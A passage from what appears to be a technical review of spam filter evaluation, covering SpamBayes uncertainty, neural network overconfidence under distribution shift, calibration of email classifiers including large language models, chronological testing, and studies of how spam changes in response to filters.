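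(A real SpamBayes installation would have used up to 150 words per message and its own probabilities.)

The SpamBayes formula exposes errors caused by conflicting or weak evidence, but not those that occur when the remaining evidence is fairly strong and favors the wrong class. The spam with programming terms had three clear signs of spam, but they were too few to raise S much, while H was almost exactly 1.

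Reports from users and developers fit this pattern. Meyer notes in *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes* that image spam usually ends up as "unsure" because it contains so few words. The spam with hidden news stories that Peters saw also scored near 0.5. More padding can push a message past the "unsure" range, as it did in Wittel and Wu's experiment.

Spam sent through a mailing list is harder to catch. Meyer tested SpamBayes on one mailbox in which nearly half the legitimate mail came from mailing lists. After training on about 3,000 of these legitimate messages, the filter treated the lists' standard text as strong evidence of legitimate mail. Meyer thinks this is why spam that arrived through the lists often passed. The test replaced the "unsure" range with a single threshold of 0.6, so it can't show how many of these spam messages SpamBayes would normally have rated unsure.

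A filter can also be confidently wrong about legitimate mail. Robinson gave the example of spam forwarded in a conversation between friends, where the evidence is strong on both sides and the score stays near 0.5. But Peters had a real message that contained a one-line comment and the full text of a Nigerian scam, and it scored as spam almost as firmly as the scam itself. The comment had too few legitimate words to provide strong evidence against the spam score.

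The method did not reduce errors. In a test on 20,000 legitimate and 14,000 spam messages, Peters (2002), in *spamprob combining*, counted 3 false positives and 11 false negatives with a single threshold, compared with 2 and 11 under the previous rule. The benefit was that the scores now showed which messages were doubtful. According to Meyer, users typically found 1% to 5% of their mail marked "unsure" and could check that instead of the whole spam folder.

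Robinson worried in 2002 that a middle category might give people a false sense of security, because they would check only the doubtful messages and assume the rest were classified correctly. His concern applies especially to spam written to get past a filter, since a successfully disguised message falls outside that category and people don't check it.

The developers also disagreed about what the number means. Graham preferred a probability to a score because everyone knows what a probability is. Peters (2003), in *How low can you go?*, wrote that the SpamBayes result is not a probability and that treating it as one can only cause confusion. A score of 0.06 does not mean that 6% of such messages are spam. Finding the actual percentage requires counting how many messages with that score turn out to be spam, and the count is valid only while the mail stays similar.

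### Neural networks far from their training data

Many neural networks, though they do more than add one weight per word, behave like linear classifiers once an input is far enough from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks that use the ReLU, a common component that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

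A network of this kind divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a different linear formula in each. Take an input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number α. Because the number of regions is finite and their boundaries are straight, αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it. Inside that region, the score for class k is

α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are constants. The gap between the top class and any other grows in proportion to α, so the network's confidence in the top class approaches 100%. The proof holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have the same vₖ in a region.

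A common correction called *temperature scaling* divides every score by a constant T, chosen to give good calibration on held-out data. It does not prevent this overconfidence, because a large enough α still makes the gap as wide as one likes after the division. Refusing to decide when confidence is low doesn't help either, because the confidence is high. Hein and colleagues also showed that a design that scores an input by its distance from stored examples gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data. The overconfidence therefore comes from a popular classifier design, and other designs can avoid it.

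The theorem has limited application to email. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, which is true of word counts in principle but not of image pixels or embeddings scaled to a fixed length. Language models also contain components that are not piecewise linear, so the proof does not apply to them as it stands. And a respelled message may not be as far from the training data as the theorem requires. The proof shows that a network will not automatically become less confident about unfamiliar inputs, but it does not determine what a given filter will do with a given message.

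Ovadia and colleagues compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and online advertisements, making the test data more and more different from the training data. As the difference grew, accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates got worse with every method. Methods that were well calibrated on ordinary test data usually weren't well calibrated on the changed data. In a simple image test, most methods gave high confidence to pictures from an entirely different collection, for which none of the available answers was right.

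The text results were less stark. A small network trained on posts from ten internet discussion groups was generally less certain about posts from ten other groups, and least certain about sentences from an unrelated collection. Temperature scaling did little to raise its uncertainty about the other groups. *Ensembles*, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did best. This test differs from spam filtering because posts from the other groups fit none of the network's categories, whereas disguised spam has a correct label that the filter fails to give.

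The advertising test is closer to obfuscation because the researchers replaced some of the categories describing each advertisement with random new tokens. Temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction, so adjusting confidence to fit the old data made it less reliable on the new data. Still, the replacements were random, which makes the test easier than disguised spam, for the reason described earlier. Temperature scaling would not fix the invented example either. With T = 2, the disguised message's score of −3 becomes −1.5, and the filter still gives it an 82% probability of being legitimate.

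Later work by Wiles and colleagues found that larger models and larger training sets tended to improve both accuracy and calibration on changed data, according to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on disagreement between human labellers.

Better calibration still would not make a filter's confidence a measure of how familiar a message is. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not remove the basic confusion between an input that is hard to classify and one that is unlike the training data. A conference invitation that half the recipients want gets an uncertain score even when the training data contains many like it, while spam in a new disguise may get a confident one. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) reports the same pattern in chemistry, where a model's uncertainty about new molecules depended more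 on whether similar known molecules had mixed labels than on how new the molecules were.

### Calibration measured on email

Few researchers have measured the calibration of email filters, and most of them tested on mail that resembled their calibration data. Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested three models on five collections of email. The calibration errors were small, at 0.030 for GPT-4, 0.034 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.043 for DeBERTa, a smaller model that they trained for the task.

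But they had split each collection at random and used part of it for temperature scaling, so the figures describe calibration on familiar mail after a correction for that mail. They also changed the test emails by swapping in synonyms and altering punctuation. The models gave 84% to 91% of the changed emails the same label as the originals. The published results do not include the calibration error on the changed emails, which is the figure relevant to shift.

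Without such a correction, calibration can be poor even on an unchanged test set. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared four recent systems on 1,500 emails and found that the best one had a calibration error of 0.16. It caught 98% of the phishing, but only 71% of the emails it flagged as phishing were phishing. The systems received the sender, the subject and a few summary facts, such as an urgency score and the number of spelling mistakes, but not the body of the email. Their confidence might be more accurate with the full text.

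In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 stated only eleven different probabilities across a large collection of public email, and GPT-4o only ten. Neither model gave a value between 0.3 and 0.7, so a rule that sent messages near 0.5 to a person would never have applied.

Recalibration could not fix this because it can change the eleven values but can't separate messages that share one. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of legitimate mail, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 4% both before and after temperature scaling. A different method, which set the threshold from the scores of 2,000 separate legitimate messages, reduced this to 0.8%, but the share of phishing and spam caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. That method's guarantee also assumes that future legitimate mail will be like those messages. Both models are now old, and newer ones may use a finer scale.

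The best evidence on changed mail comes from Hakim and colleagues, though they measured thresholds, not calibration error. As a cautious alternative to the 1% limit, they set each threshold above the score of every legitimate message in the old validation mail. The better of the two logistic regression classifiers still flagged 8.9% of the newer legitimate mail. It gave those messages higher phishing scores than any of the old legitimate messages, so these were not narrow misses. However, they were false positives, and the standard claim is about spam that the filter lets through.

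The evidence on missed spam is mostly single cases, and the two described here don't show how confident a filter typically is when it misses spam. Graham's message with the programming terms is an extreme example of a confident error. By contrast, *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) describes a phishing email that its model called legitimate with a confidence of only 0.71.

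The "highly confident" part of the standard claim therefore rests more on reasoning about how filters work than on measurement. That reasoning is convincing for naive Bayes, and the worked example shows that disguised words can produce a confident error in any filter that adds up evidence. How often this happens with current filters on real spam is unknown. Most of the experiments on disguised, padded and reworded spam used at least one filter that computes a score for every message, so researchers could find out with little extra work by publishing the scores of the spam that got through along with the amount.

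## Testing a filter on later mail

Researchers often test a spam filter on shuffled mail. In *ten-fold cross-validation*, they divide a labelled collection at random into ten parts, train the filter on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat this until they have tested on every part. The result is a fair estimate of how well the filter would handle more mail of the same kind, but a filter in use receives only mail that is newer than the mail it learned from.

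Shuffling hides this difference because spam arrives in campaigns of similar messages. If a collection contains five near-identical copies of an advertisement and one is in the test part, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training mail is about 99.99%. In real use, the filter has no example of a new campaign when the first copies arrive. Shuffled training mail can also contain words, disguises and senders that did not exist when the test message arrived.

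A *chronological test* avoids this. The researcher trains the filter on mail from before a cut-off date, tests it on mail from after that date, and reports the error separately for each month. In an online version, the filter classifies messages one at a time in order of arrival and receives the correct label after each decision. This is similar to having users correct the filter's mistakes, but real users correct some mistakes late and others never.

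### How little a good result on old mail guarantees

The bound from Ben-David and colleagues shows why low error on old mail is not enough. In the simplified form used earlier, it is

error on new mail ≤ error on old mail + d + λ

As before, λ is the best single classifier's combined error on old and new mail. The distance d is twice the largest gap, among the available classifiers, between how often a classifier would flag old mail and how often it would flag new mail.

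One can estimate d by training a classifier to tell old messages from new ones. If e is the lowest error that any available classifier achieves on equal numbers of each, then

d = 2(1 − 2e)

If no classifier can do better than guessing, e is 50% and d is zero.

Suppose a filter gets 1% of old mail wrong and λ is zero. If the best classifier for separating old from new mail is wrong 40% of the time, which is not much better than guessing, d is 0.4. The bound then allows the filter to get up to 41% of new mail wrong. If that classifier is wrong only 25% of the time, d is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything about new mail.

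The actual error can be well below the bound. In the grammar-tagging experiment by Ben-David and colleagues, d was about 1.8 with the original features, close to its maximum of 2, but the tagger got only about 25% of the words wrong.

Estimating d requires only unlabelled mail, but λ depends on the correct labels for new mail. Anyone who has those labels can test the filter on the new mail directly.

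### Filters tested on other collections

Jáñez-Martino and colleagues compared shuffled tests with tests on different collections of mail. They used five public collections: Ling-Spam (2000), SpamAssassin (2002–2006), Enron-Spam (2006), TREC07 (2007) and CSDMC (2010). On each, they trained four filters, one for each pairing of a word-counting method (plain counts, or counts that give rarer words more weight) with a classifier (naive Bayes or a support vector machine, SVM).

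In cross-validation within a collection, all 20 filters classified more than 95% of messages correctly. They usually did much worse on the other collections. The paper's abstract gives error rates of up to 48.81%, but that is the maximum for only one of the four designs, naive Bayes with weighted counts. Naive Bayes with plain counts, trained on CSDMC, misclassified 66.92% of Ling-Spam. A program that delivered every message would have misclassified only 17%, since 83% of Ling-Spam is legitimate.

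Jáñez-Martino and colleagues attribute the filters' decline to dataset shift and to changes in spammers' strategies. Their text presents 48.81% as the error of a filter trained on Ling-Spam, the oldest collection, but their full tables list it for a filter trained on CSDMC, the newest, and tested on Ling-Spam. The figure therefore doesn't show that a filter failed because it was out of date.

The other results don't show a particular weakness on later mail either. For each of the four designs, the test collection is newer than the training collection in ten pairings and older in another ten. Averaged over the designs, accuracy was 72.9% when the test collection was newer and 72.2% when it was older. If new tricks were the main problem, accuracy should have been clearly lower on the newer collections.

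The ranges for five of the ten pairs also don't fit well with the idea that mail becomes less alike as the years between two collections increase, whichever is older.

| Pair of collections | Years apart | Accuracy across four designs, both directions |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin and CSDMC | 4 to 8 | 88.8% to 98.6% |
| TREC07 and CSDMC | 3 | 76.5% to 86.3% |
| Enron-Spam and TREC07 | 1 | 56.9% to 85.2% |
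| SpamAssassin and Enron-Spam | 0 to 4 | 61.1% to 75.6% |
| Ling-Spam and CSDMC | 10 | 33.1% to 74.8% |

The source of the mail explains more. SpamAssassin and CSDMC both drew on messages from public forums, while the legitimate mail in Enron-Spam came from six employees of one company. Ling-Spam, the dataset on which Hakim and colleagues also got their worst thresholds, came from a mailing list for linguists. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues suggest that similar sources may explain the smaller declines.

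SpamAssassin and CSDMC may share messages. An SVM trained on CSDMC classified 98.64% of SpamAssassin correctly, almost the same as its 99.04% on CSDMC. The researchers removed the SpamAssassin messages that Enron-Spam contained, but they used CSDMC unmodified and don't report checking it for overlap.

The collections differ in both age and source, so the experiment can't measure how fast a filter's accuracy declines over time. It is better evidence that a filter with excellent results on one organisation's mail may be useless on another's.

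### Tests that contain only spam

Part of the same study comes closer to isolating the effect of age. Bruce Guenter has published spam from his mailbox every month since 1998, and Jáñez-Martino and colleagues ran all 20 filters on the English-language spam in his archive from 2010 and 2018. On average, the filters caught 77.5% of the 2010 spam and 75.7% of the 2018 spam. Twelve filters caught less of the later spam, and eight caught more.

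The best result came from an SVM trained on TREC07, which caught 97.23% of the 2018 spam even though its training mail was eleven years old. But the same filter wrongly flagged 73.27% of the legitimate mail in Enron-Spam. At those rates, in a mailbox with equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, 43% of the messages in the spam folder would be legitimate.

A test that contains only spam can't measure how often a filter flags legitimate mail. A filter that flagged every message would score 100% on such a test, so the share of spam caught means little without a false positive rate from comparable legitimate mail.

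The filters trained on Enron-Spam also did well on Guenter's archive, catching 81% to 91% of the spam. Enron-Spam includes some of Guenter's spam from 2004 and 2005, so these filters were trained partly on spam from the same source. The SVMs among them flagged 31% to 50% of the legitimate mail in the other collections.

### Two mailboxes over several months

Following the same mailbox over time is a better way to measure how quickly a filter loses accuracy. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) followed two mailboxes in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*. The first belonged to someone in an English-speaking country who received 160,000 messages in about eight months, only 8,017 of them legitimate. The second belonged to someone in a French-speaking country who received about 207,000 messages in eleven months, including many newsletters.

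Their filter used logistic regression on sequences of four characters taken from the first 3,500 characters of each message. They always tested it on the most recent month and trained it on one earlier month, which they moved further back with each run. Because the test mail stayed the same, an unusually difficult test month could not make the filter appear to age.

The error is 1 − AUC. AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail flagged, as the filter's threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so an error of 0.02% means that the filter puts about one such pair in 5,000 in the wrong order.

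This measure doesn't depend on the share of spam, which is useful because the French mailbox went from about one spam message per legitimate message to about eight. It also doesn't depend on the threshold, which can be a weakness. If every score rose by the same amount, 1 − AUC would stay the same, but more legitimate messages would cross the threshold. The thresholds that Hakim and colleagues set on old mail failed in much this way.

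In the English mailbox, the error was 0.02% with the newest training mail, 0.2% with training mail about six months old, and 0.1% with mail about seven months old. The six-month error was ten times higher than the error with the newest mail, but still small, at one pair in 500.

In the French mailbox, the error rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% as the training mail aged by most of a year. The confidence interval ran from roughly 0.005% to 0.05% throughout, so the increase could be due to chance.

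Martins da Cruz and Cormack concluded that filters trained on older mail can sometimes remain acceptable, contrary to the common belief that training mail must be recent. They did not generalise this finding because they had tested one type of classifier on two mailboxes for less than a year, and they thought Naive Bayes might behave differently.

The headers helped keep the filter accurate. A filter that used only headers did almost as well as one that used whole messages, while one that used only message bodies did much worse. As its training mail aged, the body-only filter's error rose from 0.6% to 1.7% in the English mailbox and from 0.02% to 0.1% in the French one. The researchers suggest that spammers change their wording more often than the networks they send from. A test on message text alone may therefore exaggerate how fast a filter that also uses headers loses accuracy.

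### A filter that learned to recognise new mail

Martins da Cruz and Cormack also tried replacing only half of the training mail. This is realistic because a provider can collect fresh spam at trap addresses that nobody uses for real mail, while fresh legitimate mail has to come from users. One would expect new spam with old legitimate mail to work better than old mail of both kinds.

It worked worse in the English mailbox. Even when the legitimate mail was only one or two months older than the spam, the filter marked far more legitimate messages as spam, and it missed almost no spam. Combining old spam with new legitimate mail had the opposite effect. The filter was "learning to recognize new messages, not spam".

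Naive Bayes shows how this can happen. Suppose a mail server gets a new name, which appears in 60% of incoming spam and 60% of incoming legitimate mail. The name is not evidence of spam, so its weight should be zero. But if the training set combines new spam with old legitimate mail, the name appears in 60% of the spam and almost none of the legitimate messages. If the filter estimates its share in legitimate mail at 0.1%, it treats the name as 600 times as common in spam and gives it a large positive weight. New legitimate messages that contain the name then look like spam to the filter.

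The researchers first removed the headers altogether. That eliminated the harm from mixing old and new mail, but it also raised the overall error nearly tenfold, because the headers contained much of the useful evidence. They then looked for the features that revealed a message's age. To find them, they trained the same filter to separate the newest training month from the oldest and examined which features it relied on. They found and removed several:

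- Dates in the headers.
- Dates in the line that introduces a quoted reply.
- Time-zone codes that showed whether daylight saving time was in effect.
- Names of mail servers that administrators had changed.
- Version numbers of mail server software.
- Message identifiers and section markers that programs had generated from the time.
- Seasonal phrases, such as thanks for a great 2006.

Removing only the explicit header dates made no measurable difference. When the other cues were also removed, the filter was as accurate as before when trained on new mail, and mixing old and new mail in training did much less harm. In the English mailbox, training on old spam and new legitimate mail now worked nearly as well as training on new mail of both kinds.

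Ben-David and colleagues estimated d the same way, by training a classifier to separate old mail from new. Martins da Cruz and Cormack used such a classifier to find differences that were unrelated to spam and could safely be removed. Removing them made old and new mail harder to tell apart without reducing the filter's accuracy.

Some cues to a message's age cannot be removed because they are part of what people write about. Spam about the 2008 US presidential election, for example, shows roughly when it was sent. The researchers also tried a collection based on mail from Enron, but found it unsuitable for studying age. The number of legitimate messages jumped from 2,630 in September 2001 to 10,413 in October, around the time of the company's collapse, and the mail from those months was easy to recognise.

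The same leak can affect public collections. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* (Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras, 2006) describes Enron-Spam, which combines the legitimate mail of Enron users with "fresh spam messages". The collection preserves the order of messages within each class, but the two classes still differ in age. In a shuffled test, a filter can gain accuracy by separating one company's old mail from newer spam, and readers can't tell from the score how much this contributed. Fumera et al. and Berjawi et al. also tested newer spam or phishing against legitimate Enron mail, so the same effect may have raised their scores.

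### Text messages collected over five years

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SpamDam*, measured ageing in filters for text messages. They collected 76,577 spam texts that people had posted on Twitter and Weibo, a Chinese social network, between 2018 and 2023. They then trained a multilingual language model four times, each time including messages up to a later year. The table gives the share of spam each version caught in the first quarter of later years. (The 2021 version has no figures for 2019 to 2021 because its training period included those years.)

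| Training messages up to | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 77.7% | 60.3% | 82.6% | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| 2015 | 68.4% | 52.3% | 73.5% | 66.2% | 70.3% |
| 2018 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| 2021 | – | – | – | 99.9% | 100% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the older and newer versions to outdated training data. If age were the main cause, the 2012 version should have become steadily worse, but it caught about as much spam in 2023 as in 2019. The 2015 version had newer training data but did worse than the 2012 version in every period. The 2018 version lost less than one percentage point in four years.

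The big improvement came when the training data first included messages from Twitter and Weibo, where all the later test messages came from. These messages also added many languages. The spam in the 2012 training data was all in English, while only 35% of the Twitter spam was in English and almost 96% of the Weibo spam was in Chinese. The table therefore mainly shows the benefit of training on the same sources and languages as the test messages.

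Even the near-perfect results should be read with caution, because the dated tests contained only spam. All the legitimate training texts came from the 2012 and 2015 collections, so every training message from 2018 or later was spam. A model could score well by recognising the newer source, much as the filter in the English mailbox recognised new mail.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that something like this happened. A model of the same design, trained on all the collected messages, flagged 70.8% of legitimate messages in a test where most of them were ordinary tweets. When the researchers added ordinary tweets to the training data as legitimate examples, the rate fell to 0.7%. They didn't publish false positive rates on recent messages for the four versions in the table.

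### A comparison with malware

Time order can matter much more in other areas of security. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, tested two published detectors of malicious Android apps on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. In ten-fold cross-validation, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When the researchers trained them on 2014 apps and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

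In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. The better of the two original detectors fell from 0.85 to 0.47, and a neural network using the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36. They found less change over time in malicious Windows programs and PDF files, so even within malware the rate of decline depends on the type of file. The Android figures show how much a random split can conceal, but they don't predict how fast a spam filter's performance will decline.

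The malware tests also confirm that the two classes should come from the same period, because a mismatch can make a detector look better or worse than it is. If the malicious apps are older than the harmless ones, a detector can separate them by looking for Android functions that did not exist when the malicious apps appeared. Using different periods for the two classes raised the better detector's F1 score from 0.58 to 0.77 in the original study, but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 in the extended one.

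F1 also depends on how much of the test set is malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues trained one detector on data that was 90% malware. Its F1 was 0.45 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.94 when 90% were. The same would happen with spam. A filter that catches 95% of spam and flags 5% of legitimate mail has a precision of 95% when half the mail is spam, but only 68% when a tenth is.

To summarise results over time, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed the *area under time*, or AUT. If f₁, f₂, …, f_N are the scores in N successive months, then

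AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σₖ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁) / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

AUT is close to an ordinary average of the monthly scores, with half weight for the first and last months. Over 24 months, a neural network had an AUT of 0.64 and the better of the original detectors had 0.58, but that detector did better in the first few months. Someone who retrains every few months might prefer the original detector despite its lower AUT, so a report should also include the monthly scores.

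### Checklist for a fair test

Pendlebury and colleagues require training data that predates the test data, classes from the same period, and a realistic mix of classes. For a spam filter, a fair test should meet these conditions and several others:

1. **Order:** Use only mail from before the test period to train the filter, choose its features and set its threshold.
2. **Matching classes:** Take spam and legitimate mail from the same recipients and the same months, in both training and testing.
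3. **Realistic mix:** Keep the share of spam close to what the filter will meet in use, or report how precision changes with that share.
4. **Age cues:** Train a classifier to separate old mail from new, inspect the features it uses, and remove those that reveal only the date or the collection.
5. **Near-copies:** Report separately how the filter does on campaigns that have no similar message in the training mail.
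6. **Both errors:** Report false positives and missed spam for each month at a threshold fixed in advance, along with any measure that ignores the threshold.
7. **Uncertainty:** Give confidence intervals, especially when the filter makes few errors, and don't treat a small rise as ageing if chance could explain it.
8. **Age or source:** Before blaming age for a decline, repeat the test within one mailbox, and check whether a filter trained on newer mail does just as badly on older mail.

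## Telling a spammer's reaction from ordinary change

A test on later mail can show that a filter is losing accuracy without showing why. Some spam would change even if nobody filtered email, because sellers advertise different things at Christmas and new products appear. Spam also changes because of the filter, when senders notice that their messages no longer arrive and rewrite them.

The cause of a change in spam matters to whoever runs the filter. If spam is only following the seasons and the market, retraining on recent mail fixes the problem until the next season or product. If spammers are reacting to the filter, retraining gives them a reason to change their spam again, and the more spam the retrained filter catches, the stronger that reason is.

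The cause of the change also affects how well a test on old mail predicts a new filter's performance. If spam changes for reasons unrelated to filters, last year's spam is a reasonable guide. But if spammers react to filters, they wrote last year's spam to get past a different one, and the test leaves out how they would respond to the new one.

### Ordinary change

In *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), Fawcett tried to show data-mining researchers how much a real stream of mail varies. No public collection held one person's spam and legitimate mail in order of arrival, so he combined the spam another person received in 2002, about 146 messages a week, with his own saved legitimate mail from that year, about 12 messages a week. The weekly share of spam in the combined mail ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

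No real person had that mailbox, and the saved messages leave out legitimate mail that Fawcett read and deleted, so the true spam shares would have been lower. But he also cites Kristian Eide, who counted spam and legitimate mail in his own account for a month and found daily spam shares from 0.32 to 0.9. The prior odds of spam differ 19-fold between the lowest and highest days, which is a large prior shift for one mailbox in one month.

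The words in spam changed too. Fawcett used a chi-squared test to find words that appeared much more often in a given week than their yearly average would suggest. Words such as "free", "click" and "adult" kept coming back throughout the year. "Nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" jumped together in week 18, when a money-transfer scam was going round. "Christmas" rose late in the year, and Fawcett presumed it would do so every year, though he had only one year of data. He described spam as "a superimposition of constant, periodic and episodic phenomena".

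Spam can change even when spammers know nothing about filters. Fawcett reports that one wave of Nigerian scams declined quickly after police arrested those responsible. In April 2003 spammers flooded inboxes with offers of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", and soon stopped. Fawcett treats the arms race with filters as a separate reason for change and gives examples of disguised words, but he did not measure how much of the change it caused.

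### A claim that spam changes slowly

At about the same time, Terry Sullivan argued that spam did change, "but *very* slowly", with long stable periods between bursts of change. He and his colleagues had examined about 2,500 spam messages from two and a half years, he wrote in *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), a message to the Anti-Spam Research Group's mailing list.

*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) describes how Sullivan reached this result. He ran SpamAssassin's rules on the messages and then used principal component analysis, which combines measurements that rise and fall together into a few composite ones. Two composites accounted for 86% of the variation in the data. The larger, with 70%, stayed the same over time, and only the smaller, with 16%, changed.

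Sullivan's sample was small and came from one person. Juntunen (2004) wrote on the SpamBayes developers' list that he had supplied the data and had saved all his spam since late 2000. The single source may matter less than it seems, because Sullivan's group also compared several collections and found that everyone gets much the same spam.

Montanaro (2004), replying to Juntunen on the list, made the better objection that a share of statistical variation doesn't measure how much spam a filter would catch. If the 86% figure were a catch rate, he would have had to look through another 23,000 spam messages since mid-December. He argued that a filter needs to catch more than 99% of spam, so a small changing part can matter a great deal.

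The rules also limit the changes Sullivan could detect. SpamAssassin's developers write them for tricks they already know, so a new trick that matches no rule doesn't register as change. The rules mostly describe how a message is built, whereas Fawcett counted words. Spammers could well have sold something different every week while using the same mailing software for years, which would make both men's findings correct.

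### Six releases of one filter

Guerra and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using filters of different ages. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million messages collected by Bruce Guenter's spam traps between March 1998 and February 2010. They used only rules about the messages themselves, because lists of known spam senders from past years no longer existed. For each message, they then found the release with the most rules that matched it.

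Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. Guerra and colleagues concluded that developers base a release on the spam they have seen, and that "as soon as it is released, spammers start to adapt".

The first half of that explanation is enough to produce the pattern. Suppose spammers ignore filters but replace a quarter of their tricks each year as fashions change. Rules written from the spam of 2006 would cover all the tricks in use that year, 75% of those in use in 2007, and 56% in 2008. The rules would fit the year before their release best and later years less well, even if no spammer reacted to them.

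Release 3.2.0 lost its lead faster than that, but it could have done so without matching any fewer rules, because its lead also depended on how well other releases matched. Release 3.3.0 came out in June 2009, after its developers had seen the spam of 2007 and 2008, and it was the best match for the few years before its release, except 2006.

The archive also changed at the same time. Wang, Irani and Pu, in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013), report that one of Guenter's traps, which accepted mail for any address at its domain, caused a spike in volume in 2006, and that Guenter switched it off after that year. Most of the extra messages duplicated spam that other traps received, but the duplicates would still have given some campaigns more weight in 2006 than in 2007. Guerra and colleagues noticed that some peculiarities of the 2006 spam soon disappeared and took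 this as a response to the new release, but the trap could explain some of the change.

Another part of their study suggests that release 3.2.0 kept working. They sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases detected them. Release 3.2.0 detected 98% of one group and practically all of another, and these two groups made up nearly 70% of the spam in early 2010. So three years after it came out, the release would still have caught at least two thirds of the spam in the traps, even without its sender lists.

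The larger of those two groups still made up almost half of all spam, although both of the newest releases detected it. In the same months, an older release matched about 40% of messages better than the newest did. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders relied on old mailing software or still believed in old methods. If so, the spammer who studies each new filter and adapts is only one of many senders, and most others react slowly or not at all.

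### What happens to a trick after a filter detects it

In 2006, Pu and Webb took a closer view by using SpamAssassin's rules to follow one trick at a time, and they borrowed their terms from biology. In *extinction*, a trick's use declines to zero or nearly zero. In *co-existence*, spammers keep using a trick although filters detect it. The third group, *complex*, held tricks whose use varied a lot or combined several patterns.

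Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), repeated the study on 169,274 spam messages from 2003 to 2007.

| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 48% | 51% |
| Co-existence | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | 39% | 18% |

In both studies, about half the tricks count as extinct, but filters did not necessarily eliminate that many, because some of the tricks may never have been common. Pu and Webb had not published their procedure for sorting the tricks, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. The new procedure also counts tricks that were absent throughout as extinct, and a trick missing in the final month could not count as co-existing.

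Pu and Webb thought filters had made spammers give up one trick, the use of HTML to break up or hide words. It spread in 2003 and slowly declined from the end of that year. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin first included rules named HTML_OBFUSCATE in release 3.0.0, and took the release date as support for this explanation. But that release came out in June 2004, about half a year after the decline began. It can't have started the decline, though it may have contributed to it later. Another filter may have caught the trick earlier.

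Guerra and colleagues also compared how common each trick was before and after SpamAssassin began to detect it. These are some of the largest changes in each direction:

| Trick | Detected from | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message identifier | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
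| Sending computer gives a numeric address as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Drug names | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

Most tricks became less common after a filter release began to detect them, but this does not by itself show that spammers were reacting to the filter. Developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, so they tend to add each rule when the trick is near its peak. The trick will usually become less common afterwards, whatever the filter does.

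A spam run that ends on its own can look like a reaction to a filter. Microsoft's *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006) describes spam with the subject "Dan Rather must be fired!", which appeared in September 2004 after a controversy over a television report. The writer predicted that the run would last less than ten days, because most runs did, and it lasted nine. A filter rule released on the fifth day would have seemed to end it in four days.

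Separating a spammer's reaction from a natural decline requires knowing how much a trick's use would have fallen if filters had not detected it. Suppose a trick falls from 10% of spam to 4% in the year after a filter starts to detect it. If similar tricks that no filter detected fell from 10% to 5% that year, only one of the six percentage points is likely to be a reaction. Guerra and colleagues had no comparison group of undetected tricks.

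The tricks that spread after detection don't prove that spammers ignored the filter, either. A single SpamAssassin rule rarely decides what happens to a message, so a spammer may lose little by continuing to trigger it. Some of these features may also be hard to avoid. Five of the ten growing tricks that Guerra and colleagues list concern the name a sending computer gives when it connects. Spammers were moving to networks of infected home computers in those years, which could have made such names more common regardless of the rules.

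### Changes that make sense only as a reaction

The type of change is sometimes a clue to its cause. At a 2004 conference, Geoff Hulten of Microsoft compared two sets of spam sent to Hotmail users about a year apart. According to an attendee's notes on the Apache Software Foundation's website, advertising for Viagra and similar products rose from 17% of spam to 34%, while graphic pornography fell from 13% to 7%. These are changes in what spammers were selling, which could have happened without any influence from filters.

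The average number of evasion tricks per message also rose, from 1.33 to 1.73. In 2003, Hulten found no spam that added links to respectable websites next to the sender's own, but by 2004 this trick was in 10% of the spam. Such links don't help to sell anything and might even draw customers away, so senders most likely added them because filters had begun to check links. The same reasoning applies to invisible characters and hidden stories.

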